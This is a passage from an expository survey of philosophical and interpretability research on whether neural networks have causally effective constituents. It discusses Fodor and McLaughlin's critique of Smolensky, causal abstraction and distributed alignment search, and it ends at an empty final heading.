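Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, presented Smolensky with a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are no basis for a theory of the mind. If they explain it with processes that respond to the constituents of representations, they merely implement a symbol system. Smolensky hoped that distributed representations would offer a third possibility.

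Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the constituents of a tensor product are not present in it. They stipulated that one expression is a genuine constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", meaning that every instance of the whole must come with an instance of the part. A written sentence about John and Mary contains the word "John", but the activations (3, 1, 4, −2) contain neither John's vector (2, 1) nor his part (2, 2, 1, 1). They argued that a constituent can't cause anything if it isn't present.

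Smolensky compared the constituents to the notes of a chord. The notes' sound waves add up to a single complex wave, yet a listener can pick out each note. Tetzlaff objected that when a chord is recorded on tape, the magnetic pattern is not any of the patterns the notes would have left if recorded separately. In his view, a pattern that would have existed only in other circumstances cannot have effects in the actual ones. He added that each connection in a network multiplies one unit's activation by one weight, so no step of the processing operates on a constituent.

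This objection is right that no unit or group of units holds John, but it goes too far, as replacing John with Sue shows. Suppose a later unit has weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0, and so computes the first of the recovery sums. John's part contributes 1 + 1 = 2 to its activation, and Mary's part contributes ½ − ½ = 0. Replacing John with Sue raises the activation from 2 to 4, but replacing Mary with anyone else does not change it. The unit's activation therefore depends on who the lover is and not on who is loved, even though each of its connections carries a mixture of the two. If causal powers are what a state would bring about in different circumstances, this is enough for John's part to have causal powers of its own.

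A defender of Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the four activations have all the effects and that the parts are only a way of describing them. The pattern (3, 1, 4, −2) is also the sum of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 3, −3), and nobody would call those its constituents. The reason to prefer one division over another is how the rest of the network uses the pattern. A later layer that received only the first and third activations would get 3 and 4 for both thoughts, so its output would not depend on who loves whom. Whether a constituent has effects of its own therefore depends on both the representation and the processes that act on it, and one has to examine the particular network to find out.

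Another part of the objection still stands. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted systematicity to follow as a matter of law, but the tensor scheme does not guarantee that a network that handles "John loves Mary" properly will also handle "Mary loves John" properly. Hadley remarked that if their argument is correct, other existing networks would probably do no better than Smolensky's. The standard is demanding, and a symbol system could also fail it if a programmer gave it a rule that worked for some names and not for others.

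In *Language of Thought* (1997), Aydede pointed out that Fodor and McLaughlin had hardly argued for their claim that processing can respond only to constituents that are explicitly present, and he considered it an open empirical question. But he also denied that a network whose tensor constituents had effects would refute Fodor. The hypothesis that people think in a language-like code concerns the code's structure and whether processes respond to it, and how the hardware stores that structure is a separate issue. In Aydede's view, such a network would be a new kind of support for Fodor's theory. Fodor argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) that Smolensky's solution still didn't work.

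### Replacing words inside a trained network

People had designed all of these representations. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos and colleagues, including McCoy and Smolensky, investigated whether an ordinary network develops such constituents by itself.

Their network translated commands from a small artificial language called SCAN into sequences of actions. "Jump opposite left", for example, means to turn left twice and then jump. An encoder read the command word by word and ended in a state of 100 activations. A decoder then produced the actions from that state alone. The network was not designed to favor tensor products. After training, it translated 98.47% of the test commands correctly.

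Soulos and colleagues next trained a second network to approximate the encoder's final state by a sum of tensor products, followed by a linear transformation. The words were the fillers, and the second network had to learn the roles itself. It used 16 of the 50 available. To test the approximation, the researchers gave it to the decoder in place of the real state, and the decoder's output was right for 94.83% of the commands. Role schemes devised by people did much worse. Numbering the words from left to right gave 6.68%, and the best of these schemes, which defined a word's role by the words on either side of it, gave 44%.

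The researchers replaced words one at a time to test whether each word's part of the state has the right effects, which a good approximation of the whole state doesn't show. They took the encoder's state for "jump opposite left", subtracted the product for "opposite" and its role, and added the product for "around" and the role that "around" has in the new command. The decoder should then output the actions for "jump around left", which are to turn left and jump repeatedly. Apart from the change of role, this is the same arithmetic that replaced John with Sue, applied to activations that nobody designed. In one example, they made five successive replacements in the command "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", and the actions were correct after every step. They report high accuracy even for long series of replacements.

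None of the 100 units stands for "opposite", but subtracting that word's contribution and adding that of "around" changes the behaviour as the meanings of the two words require. The researchers predicted the specific new sequence of actions that the decoder then produced. This counts against the claim that constituents must be explicitly present to have effects.

The constituents were less independent of one another than Fodor's symbols, however. Soulos and colleagues replaced a word only with another of the same grammatical kind, and they did not replace "and" or "after", because either word alters the roles of many others. Some of the replacements they did make still changed the roles of neighbouring words, so they had to update those roles too. For example, the first word in the part of a command that follows "after" can have any of three roles, depending on how the command ends. The researchers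 needed 47 rules to describe how the network assigns roles, and the rules gave exactly the right roles for 98.7% of the 20,910 commands in the language.

Other researchers had already found that networks of this kind fail badly on SCAN commands that differ systematically from those in training. Soulos and colleagues suggest that the complicated roles may explain these failures. If so, a network can have constituents with suitable effects and still lack the systematicity that constituents were supposed to explain. Smolensky would then be right that distributed constituents can be causes, and Fodor and McLaughlin would be right that such constituents don't guarantee systematicity.

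The method found little structure in four networks that encode English sentences. For InferSent, the approximation with learned roles had only about 7% less error than one that ignored word order. For Skip-thought, the approximation that ignored word order did better. These networks were trained on tasks that often depend little on word order, so the tasks may not have required detailed constituents.

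### Image networks that fail the causal test

Lovering and Pavlick looked for constituents in networks that process pictures, with a less favourable result. Their pictures belonged to 18 classes with invented names, one for each combination of three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline. A "dax", for instance, is a horizontal row of ovals with clean outlines, and a "slup" differs only in layout. The researchers examined five networks, three of which were pretrained on large collections of photographs, and used 1,000 training pictures for each class.

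They derived four tests from Fodor's theory of concepts. In each test, a linear classifier trained on the network's final activations either labeled the picture or probed for one of the three features.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names depend on the right visual features | Change one feature of a picture and keep everything else the same | About 98% of names correct |
| A concept is the same in every combination | Train a probe on some classes and apply it to others | Around 75% correct after training on one class per concept, and better after training on more |
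| Concepts can be separated | Ablate one feature and probe for all three | Near chance for the ablated feature, mostly above 75% for the others |
| Concepts have effects | Ablate one feature and have the classifier name the picture | Names still reflect the ablated feature far more often than chance |

All five networks failed the last test. After the researchers ablated layout, the classifier could still distinguish names that differ only in layout, such as "dax" and "slup". When they removed more directions, performance fell for every feature, including those they meant to preserve.

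The third and fourth tests used the same ablation, which stopped the probes from detecting layout but left the naming classifier able to use it. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the classifier relied on a different part of the representation from the one the probes had found. They suggest that a network might represent "horizontal ovals" as a separate concept from "horizontal" and "oval", and that the name might depend directly on this combined concept.

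Even if so, the combined concept might have come from its parts in an earlier layer, so the researchers checked each layer. The combinations became recognisable only after their parts did, and the overall error rates were close to what one would expect if the network built the combinations from the parts. But in most of the networks, the individual mistakes matched closely only at the final layer. If a probe misclassifies an oval as a rectangle, a name for the combination that depends on the same representation should contain the same mistake. The mismatch in earlier layers is weak evidence against a causal link, because when a network can't yet distinguish the shapes, both classifiers may be guessing, and their guesses need not agree.

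The failure of the fourth test is also weaker evidence against constituents than the successful replacements in SCAN are for them. An ablation guided by a probe can miss other copies of the same information. Soulos and colleagues largely avoided this problem by accounting for nearly everything in the encoder's state that mattered to the decoder, which made a second copy of a word unlikely. The SCAN encoder and decoder had also learned together, whereas the three pretrained image networks had never learned the invented names, which came from a classifier added after pretraining. For those networks, the test shows how the new classifier uses the activations, but not whether "oval" has effects in the processing that the network originally learned.

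### Keeping properties with their owners in language models

When a text mentions several things with different properties, a language model has to keep track of which property belongs to which thing. Researchers call this *entity binding*. For example, a model that has read "Ann has a red cup and Ben has a blue cup" should answer "red" when asked the colour of Ann's cup. To do this, it must represent which colour goes with which person, as well as the people and colours themselves.

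A good intervention on binding would swap which person has which colour without changing the people or the colours. Such a change can be simple, as in the four-unit example, where reversing the signs of the second and fourth activations turns (3, 1, 4, −2) into (3, −1, 4, 2), and "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same operation swaps any other pair, so the researcher does not need to know who the two people are. The corresponding change in a language model should make it answer "blue" for Ann and "red" for Ben.

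Geiger and colleagues describe a growing body of research that assumes a linear transformation of a model's activations will reveal the relevant causal structure if the model has it. They include studies of entity binding by Feng and Steinhardt (2024), Dai and colleagues (2024) and Prakash and colleagues (2025). Smolensky's scheme satisfies this assumption because fixed weights recover the filler of each role whatever the other fillers are. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly.

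The assumption can fail in smaller networks. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. As Geiger and colleagues describe the result, the direction of a vector encoded the symbol, and its order of magnitude encoded the position. In a simplified version with two activations, symbol A adds to the first and symbol B to the second, by 1 in the first position, 0.1 in the second and 0.01 in the third. The sequence A, B, A is then (1.01, 0.1). Changing the last symbol to B moves 0.01 from the first number to the second, which gives (1, 0.11). Each symbol therefore makes a separate contribution, which a researcher can replace if they know which symbol is there. But no direction contains only the third symbol. Copying the first activation from another sequence would interfere with every position that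 holds an A, so a researcher who tried only that kind of intervention could wrongly conclude that the representation has no separate parts.

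## Judging whether two pairs match: the method of causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* extends the basic test from single states to a system of states. The researcher writes a simple model whose variables have obvious contents, then checks whether changing the network's states has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables. One of the best-studied examples uses a task that psychologists give to children and animals.

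### The task and a simple model of it

The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether they show the same relation. Two squares followed by two circles should get a "yes", because both pairs match. A square and a triangle followed by a circle and a star should also get a "yes", because neither pair matches. A square and a triangle followed by two circles should get a "no".

The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version of the task in 1983. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and other primates have not. Children can do it from about the age of two, but like chimpanzees they need some help from symbols. Some researchers concluded that the task requires a symbolic mind and that neural networks would fail to generalize to new objects. Networks trained in the standard way have since generalized successfully.

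The obvious way to solve the task has three steps, and a simple model can represent each one as a variable. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it does not. B₂ does the same for the second pair. C, the answer, is 1 ("yes") if B₁ and B₂ are equal, including when both are 0. The content of B₂ is a whole proposition, that the second pair matches.

A network that always answers correctly need not work in this way. It could give the same answers by keeping a record of all four objects until the last step, or by working out only whether the first pair matches and doing everything else in a single step. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines image-reading networks, some of which relied on the colour of the ink instead of the digits. Those networks scored 100% on new images of the usual kind, because the colour was never misleading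 in those images. But the simple model that the task was meant to teach made wrong predictions for 52% of the interventions on these networks.

### When a simple model describes a network

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the rules in order. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, if both pairs match, B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. Intervening to set B₂ to 0 changes C to 0, even though the objects on the table stay the same.

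A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for each unit. An *alignment map* assigns a group of units to each variable of the simple model and specifies which states of those units stand for which values. It can leave some units out. Changing the state of the units assigned to B₂ then counts as setting B₂ to the value the new state stands for.

The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if the following equation holds for every intervention *i* in a chosen set:

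τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(M_ω(i))

N is the network and M is the simple model. The function τ translates states of the network into values of the simple variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting state with τ. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention with ω and runs the simple model under it. The two results must be equal.

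The equation makes the fit reading of Fodor's claim precise. Its left side depends on the causal powers of the network's states, and its right side depends on what should happen given their contents. If the only interventions in the set are choices of input, it requires little more than correct answers. It becomes a demanding test when the set includes changes to the states between input and output.

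### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard designed a small network that satisfies the equation. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Numbers x₁ to x₄ stand for the four objects. The first hidden layer compares the objects within each pair:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it does not, one of them is positive and the other is 0, so that h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference. The second hidden layer compares the two differences and also records each one:

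g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)  g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

g₃ = h₁ + h₂  g₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is

y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". The last two terms matter when both pairs differ by unequal amounts. For the input (3, 0, 1, 0), the differences are 3 and 1, so g₁ + g₂ is 2, and without the last two terms the output would be positive, which is the wrong answer. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the total below zero, so the output is 0.

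The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁ and sets B₁ to 1 when they are equal. It treats h₃ and h₄ in the same way for B₂. C is 1 when y is 0.

On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both pairs match, so every hidden unit is 0 and the output is 0. On (1, 1, 1, 0), the second pair doesn't match, and (h₃, h₄) is (1, 0). An interchange intervention copies these two values into h₃ and h₄ in the first run. The second layer becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. This output counts as "no", which is also the simple model's output when B₁ is 1 and B₂ is set to 0.

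The table adds three other swaps to this one.

| Input | Normal output | New values of (h₃, h₄) | Output after the swap | Prediction of the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 (yes) | 1, 0 | 0.01 (no) | no |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.01 (no) | 1, 0 | 0 (yes) | yes |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) | 1, 0 | 0.01 (no) | no |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 (yes) | 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) | no |

Inserting (1, 0) turns a "yes" into a "no" if the first pair matches, and a "no" into a "yes" if it doesn't. The content "the second pair differs" explains both effects, because whether that fact favours a "yes" depends on the first pair. A state that merely pushed the network towards "no" could not turn a "no" into a "yes". In the third row, replacing (0, 1) with (1, 0) leaves the answer unchanged, as it should, because both states mean that the second pair differs.

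The equation does not hold for every state a researcher could force on the network. Copying only h₃ from (1, 1, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 1) makes (h₃, h₄) equal to (1, 1). Under the rule for B₂, these equal values would count as a match and the output should be "yes", but it is 0.02, which means "no". No input puts the network into this state, since h₃ and h₄ cannot both be positive. The alignment map therefore has to leave such states undefined, and the abstraction describes the network only in states it can normally reach.

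Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that any alignment of this kind combines three simplifications. The first ignores some units, here the whole second hidden layer. The second merges several units into one variable, as with h₁ and h₂. The third merges several states into one value, as when (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "differs". They connect the third to a philosophical point about the right level of detail. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked at a disc because the disc was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, the fact that the second pair differs explains the network's answer better than the fact that h₃ is 1.

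The same researchers built a larger network for three shapes, each encoded by two numbers. The network has 81 possible inputs, so replacing the states for both pairs at once with states from two other inputs gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations. Their code checks the equation across all permitted interventions.

### When no group of units will do

Training does not normally produce a network with one neat group of units for each variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* includes a very small example of what can happen instead. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units and output are

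h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂  O = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8,

and an output above zero means "true". The network gets all four cases right. A natural guess is that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, one can run the network on (0, 1) and replace h₁ with its value on (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the guess were right, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1 and answer "true". The output is actually 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.80 = −0.26, which means "false".

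The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each input is spread over both units. Rotating the hidden values back gives new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂  y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

These equal x₁ and x₂, apart from rounding. In the new coordinates, (0, 1) is again (0, 1), and copying y₁ from the other run gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which means "true". The network is the same in both tests. The first test failed because the researcher divided the activations in the wrong way.

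A rotation is a *linear* alignment map, since each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. One reason to restrict the search to linear maps is that the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use whatever a linear map extracts. Another is that without any restriction, nearly every network would count as implementing every algorithm that solves its task, as researchers have since proved.

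### Learning the rotation

In a layer of 16 units, nobody can guess the right rotation by looking at the weights. *Distributed alignment search* learns it by trial and error. To look for B₁ and B₂, the researcher reserves some of the rotated coordinates for each variable and starts with an arbitrary rotation. A computer then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, record the layer's activations on both, and rotate them.
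2. Replace the base input's coordinates for B₁ with those from the source input. In other rounds, replace those for B₂, or both.
3. Rotate the result back, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Make the corresponding replacement in the simple model, and compare the two answers.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's answer moves closer to the simple model's.

The network's weights and the simple model stay fixed throughout, and only the rotation changes. It can change the angle from which the activations are viewed, but it cannot stretch them or discard any.

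The measure of success is *interchange-intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = swaps after which the network and the simple model agree ÷ all swaps tested

When the base and source inputs are the same, a swap changes nothing, so the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy at the task. It is much stricter when the inputs differ. A network can answer every question correctly and still have imperfect interchange accuracy, as noted in a Stanford AI Lab article on the method.

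This method finds a state by its effects, so it comes close to the circularity of inferring content from effects. But the search cannot choose the effects separately for each input, because the simple model computes the value of B₁ from the objects in the source input, and a single rotation has to work for every combination of inputs. The search must find coordinates that reflect whether the pair matches and also have the effects expected of a state with that content.

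### What the search found in a trained network

The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers on the matching task, using 1.92 million examples in which random lists of numbers stood for the objects. The networks answered every test question correctly, including those about objects they had never encountered. The researchers then looked for the variables of three simple models in the networks. The table shows the best scores in the first hidden layer.

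| Content of the variables | Learned rotation | Best group of neighbouring units | Units closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The two answers were equally common, so a change with no relevant effect would score about 0.5. The network therefore has states that behave like B₁ and B₂, but they do not coincide with any group of units the researchers tried. The search covered only 32 windows of neighbouring units, whereas a layer of 32 units can be divided into two halves in about 600 million ways. Even so, the scores of 0.60 and 0.73 suggest how much someone could miss by looking only at units.

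The perfect score came from a layer of 16 units in which each variable had eight coordinates, so the two variables filled the layer. The score was 0.97 with two coordinates per variable and 0.88 with one. The best score was 0.67 in the second hidden layer and 0.53 in the third. A plausible explanation is that the network had by then combined the two relations into an answer, leaving no separate states to replace.

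These figures are the best of three searches, and the researchers measured them on the same examples they used to find the rotation. Memorisation is still unlikely to explain the perfect score, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to store the results of 640,000 training examples.

The network could have stored the two objects and compared them later, instead of recording that the pair matches. Replacing the stored objects would then have changed the relation too. To check, the researchers searched within the coordinates that encode the first pair's relation for a smaller set that recorded which object came first. The best score, given in the row for the first object, was 0.51, no better than chance. The network appears to represent the relation without keeping the objects in a form that the researchers could swap.

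A second experiment shows why this check is needed. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction of the inference. The search found one group of coordinates that seemed to record whether the first word implies the second, and another for negation. The score was again 1.00. But a smaller set of coordinates inside the first group recorded a word's identity, with a score of 0.98. The first group had apparently recorded the two words, "taxi" and "car", rather than the content "a taxi is a kind of car".

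Both networks passed the first test perfectly, although their states seem to have different contents. A simple model with a variable for the relation predicts the same answers whether the network stores the relation itself or the things related. A researcher has to test a more detailed model as well to tell these two cases apart. The scores for BERT are also weaker evidence than those for the matching network, because a rotation of BERT's 768 activations has almost 300,000 adjustable numbers and the search used no more than 24,000 examples.

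The researchers also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which answered at chance. The search could not raise the score in small networks, but the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers, because a large random network contains more accidental structure that the search can exploit. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of a match in a small network than in a very large one. This difference matters for *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which extended the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model, by having the search also learn how many coordinates each variable needs.

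### What a partial score means

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to evaluate statements of the form "(P and Q) or R", where each letter stands for a claim that two symbols are equal or unequal. The model was right 99.7% of the time. At a point in its processing well before the answer, the search found a state that seemed to record whether the whole statement was true, with a score of 0.78. They found an explanation for this score other than partial or noisy representation.

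Li and colleagues then sorted the inputs by connecting two whenever swapping the state between them gave the predicted answer in both directions. They looked for large groups in which nearly all the inputs were connected to one another. In one group, "P and Q" was false, so the whole statement was true exactly when R was. Within this group, a state that records only R looks as if it records the answer. The failures arose when inputs from this group were mixed with inputs for which "P and Q" was true.

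Arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose the state records only R, while the network stores "P and Q" elsewhere. If R is true in the source input, which happens half the time, the swap makes the network answer "true", as predicted. If R is false, the prediction succeeds only when "P and Q" has the same value in both inputs. "P and Q" is true a quarter of the time, so the probability of this is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, which is close to the measured 0.78.

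The state's causal powers fit the content "R is true" much better than the content the researchers first assigned it. A partial score may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong content, not that the network's causal powers fail to track content. When Li and colleagues added "P and Q" to the simple model as a separate variable, the search found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the network.

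### What a perfect score leaves open

Interchange-intervention accuracy compares only the final answers. The full equation also requires the variables in between to agree, so *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) warns that even a perfect score does not establish causal abstraction in the general sense.

A more serious problem is that the search can give a high score to information the network never uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connection to anything later. Like the Sunday unit in the umbrella robot, it has no effect on the output. A rotation can still make gender appear to control the verb.

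Suppose the activation of the unused unit is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". A second activation, for grammatical number, is −0.4 for a singular subject, and the model outputs "are" whenever it is above zero. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates which, apart from a scaling factor, are the sum of the two activations and the number activation minus the gender activation. For "man" they are −1.4 and 0.6, and for "woman" they are 0.6 and −1.4. Copying the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives 0.6 and 0.6. Rotated back, this is a gender activation of 0 and a number activation of 0.6, so the model outputs "are". Gender affects the verb here only because the intervention put information about it into the number activation.

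In this example, the network's ordinary behaviour reveals the mistake, because without an intervention it outputs "is" after both nouns. One could also copy the gender unit alone and see that nothing changes. Real networks are harder to check, since they have no unit that is known to be idle. Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" with linear maps in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network, even if the map is only a rotation. The perfect score on the matching task is therefore good evidence, but not proof on its own, that the network has states like B₁ and B₂. The failure to find the identity of the first object adds a little support, because it shows that the search could not produce a high score for just any content in that network.

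### Errors and misrepresentation

Most networks make some mistakes, so a simple model that always gives the right answer cannot describe them perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this imperfection makes misrepresentation possible, as their criteria for content require. Suppose a network nearly always behaves as the simple model predicts, but one pair of different objects puts it into the state that normally goes with a match, and it gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair as matching and that this explains the error.

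The hand-built network shows that not every wrong answer has this explanation. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes". The output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "no". Yet (h₃, h₄) is (1, 0), the usual state for a second pair that differs, and the same state leads to correct answers when the first pair is (1, 1) or (1, 0). The network has represented both pairs correctly but compared them incorrectly. If a blurred camera gave a square and a slightly uneven square the same number, (h₃, h₄) would be (0, 0). The network would then treat the second pair as a match whatever the first pair was, and it would be fair to say that the network misrepresented the second pair. An interchange intervention can distinguish the two kinds of error, because a state that misrepresents a pair as matching should have the effects of a match when a researcher copies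 it into other runs.

One could object to calling either case an error. For any network that makes mistakes, one can write a more complicated model that includes them. In that model, B₂ would mean "the second pair matches, or consists of these two particular objects". The model would predict the network perfectly, and under it the network never misrepresents anything. By the strict definition, the network implements the complicated model and not the simple one.

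Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest reasons to prefer the simple model anyway. The larger system may correct the wrong answer, so that the simple model describes the behaviour the correction moves the network towards. Simple models may also predict more about untested cases. For example, if a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces does it by judging whether each pair matches, they should also manage it with arrows pointing up and down, provided they can tell the arrows apart. If they fail, the variable meant at most "these two shapes or faces are the same", not "these two are the same" in general.

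## Finding any algorithm in any network

The search on the matching task could only rotate the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible alignment map. With complicated enough maps, researchers can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Philosophers raised a similar worry about computation in general long before anyone ran such searches.

### Rocks that run programs

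Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if running a program is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Suppose a program passes through state A, then B, then A again. A rock in the morning sun gets steadily warmer, so its physical state differs from minute to minute. If we count its states in the first and third minutes as A and its state in the second as B, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. The same method works for other programs, so under such a definition we would learn nothing about a brain from the claim that it runs a particular program.

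David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object runs a program only if each component of the program's state corresponds to a different part of the object, and those parts affect one another as the components do. The rock's states can be matched to the program's sequence, but the rock fails this test because labelling its states afterwards does not show what it would have done if one component had had a different value.

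Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a precise form of Chalmers's idea, since it compares the effects of interventions on parts. A 2025 theorem shows that causal requirements of this kind are not enough to stop someone from mapping an arbitrary algorithm onto an arbitrary network, though many people had presumed they would be.

### The theorem and its proof

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if alignment maps may be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm for that task. They make five assumptions:

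- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
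- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training if their activations have unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. In the matching task, the simple model has one variable for each pair, B₁ and B₂. The map gives a layer new coordinates, each set to the input's number, so input 3 becomes (3, 3, 3). The first coordinate is assigned to B₁, the second to B₂, and the third is spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it is enough to determine the value of any variable.

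Suppose both pairs match in input 3, but only the second pair matches in input 7. Copying the first coordinate from input 7 into input 3 gives (7, 3, 3). No input produces this combination, so the map can translate it into any activations that no input produces. Under the simple model, the answer should now be "no", because B₁ comes from input 7 and B₂ from input 3, so the map translates (7, 3, 3) into activations that make the network answer "no". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and slightly different activations lead to the same answer, so each combination can have its own. Repeating the construction layer by layer covers algorithms with several steps.

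To build the map, someone has to fill in this table by running the algorithm and choosing activations that produce its answer. The network only has to turn those activations into an answer. The same method would work if the first coordinate stood for the identity of the first object instead of the relation between two objects. If such maps count, the tracking claim is true of every network that solves a task, whichever algorithm supplies the contents, so we can't learn anything from it about how any of them works.

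### What complex maps find in practice

A proof that a map exists does not show that a computer can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: one that assigned individual units to variables, a linear one, and a non-linear one. The non-linear map was a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

On the matching task, accuracy with linear maps fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original study, but accuracy with non-linear maps was nearly perfect in all three layers. The two relations therefore seemed to disappear late in the network only because linear maps could not find them there. The most complex map also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

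The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The simple algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, whose developers had published snapshots from throughout training. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size, while linear maps came close only on fully trained ones.

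An untrained model can reach 100% because the map is flexible enough to turn a swap between two different sentences into activations that happen to produce the right name. The map cannot do this when a sentence's state is swapped with itself, because that swap leaves the model's own answer unchanged. Tests that use only pairs of different sentences do not detect this failure.

Another experiment gives the clearest evidence that complex maps mislead, because Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used. The input was three pairs of objects, and A, B and C mean that the first, second and third pair match. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer through different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to use each formula, by intervening on its states during training and rewarding the outputs that the formula predicts.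 They then searched both networks for both formulas. The scores from these searches are approximate and apply from the second hidden layer, where training placed the variables.

| Formula the network was trained to use | Formula tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
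| B and (A or C) | B and (A or C) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The linear maps identified the right formula in both networks, and the non-linear maps could not tell the two apart.

Some maps that should exist were too hard to learn. On the matching task, no kind of map scored much above 50% for the identity of the first object. The activations still contained this information, because no two of 1,280,000 inputs produced identical activations. A non-linear map scored over 99% on its own training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1,280,000, apparently because it could memorise the smaller set but not the larger one. Learning was also difficult because the network produced very similar activations for inputs in which the same pairs matched. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two such inputs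 was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in which pairs matched.

How hard a map is to learn therefore provides information about the network, even though the map's existence does not. But nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be. If the limit is too strict, researchers may miss real representations, and if it is too loose, they may find ones the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. A larger map might also have succeeded with the first object, and a search can fail for mundane reasons. It failed on one of five retrained versions of the largest Pythia model, although that version had learned the task, and the researchers blamed poor training of the map.

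### Two sensors that always agree

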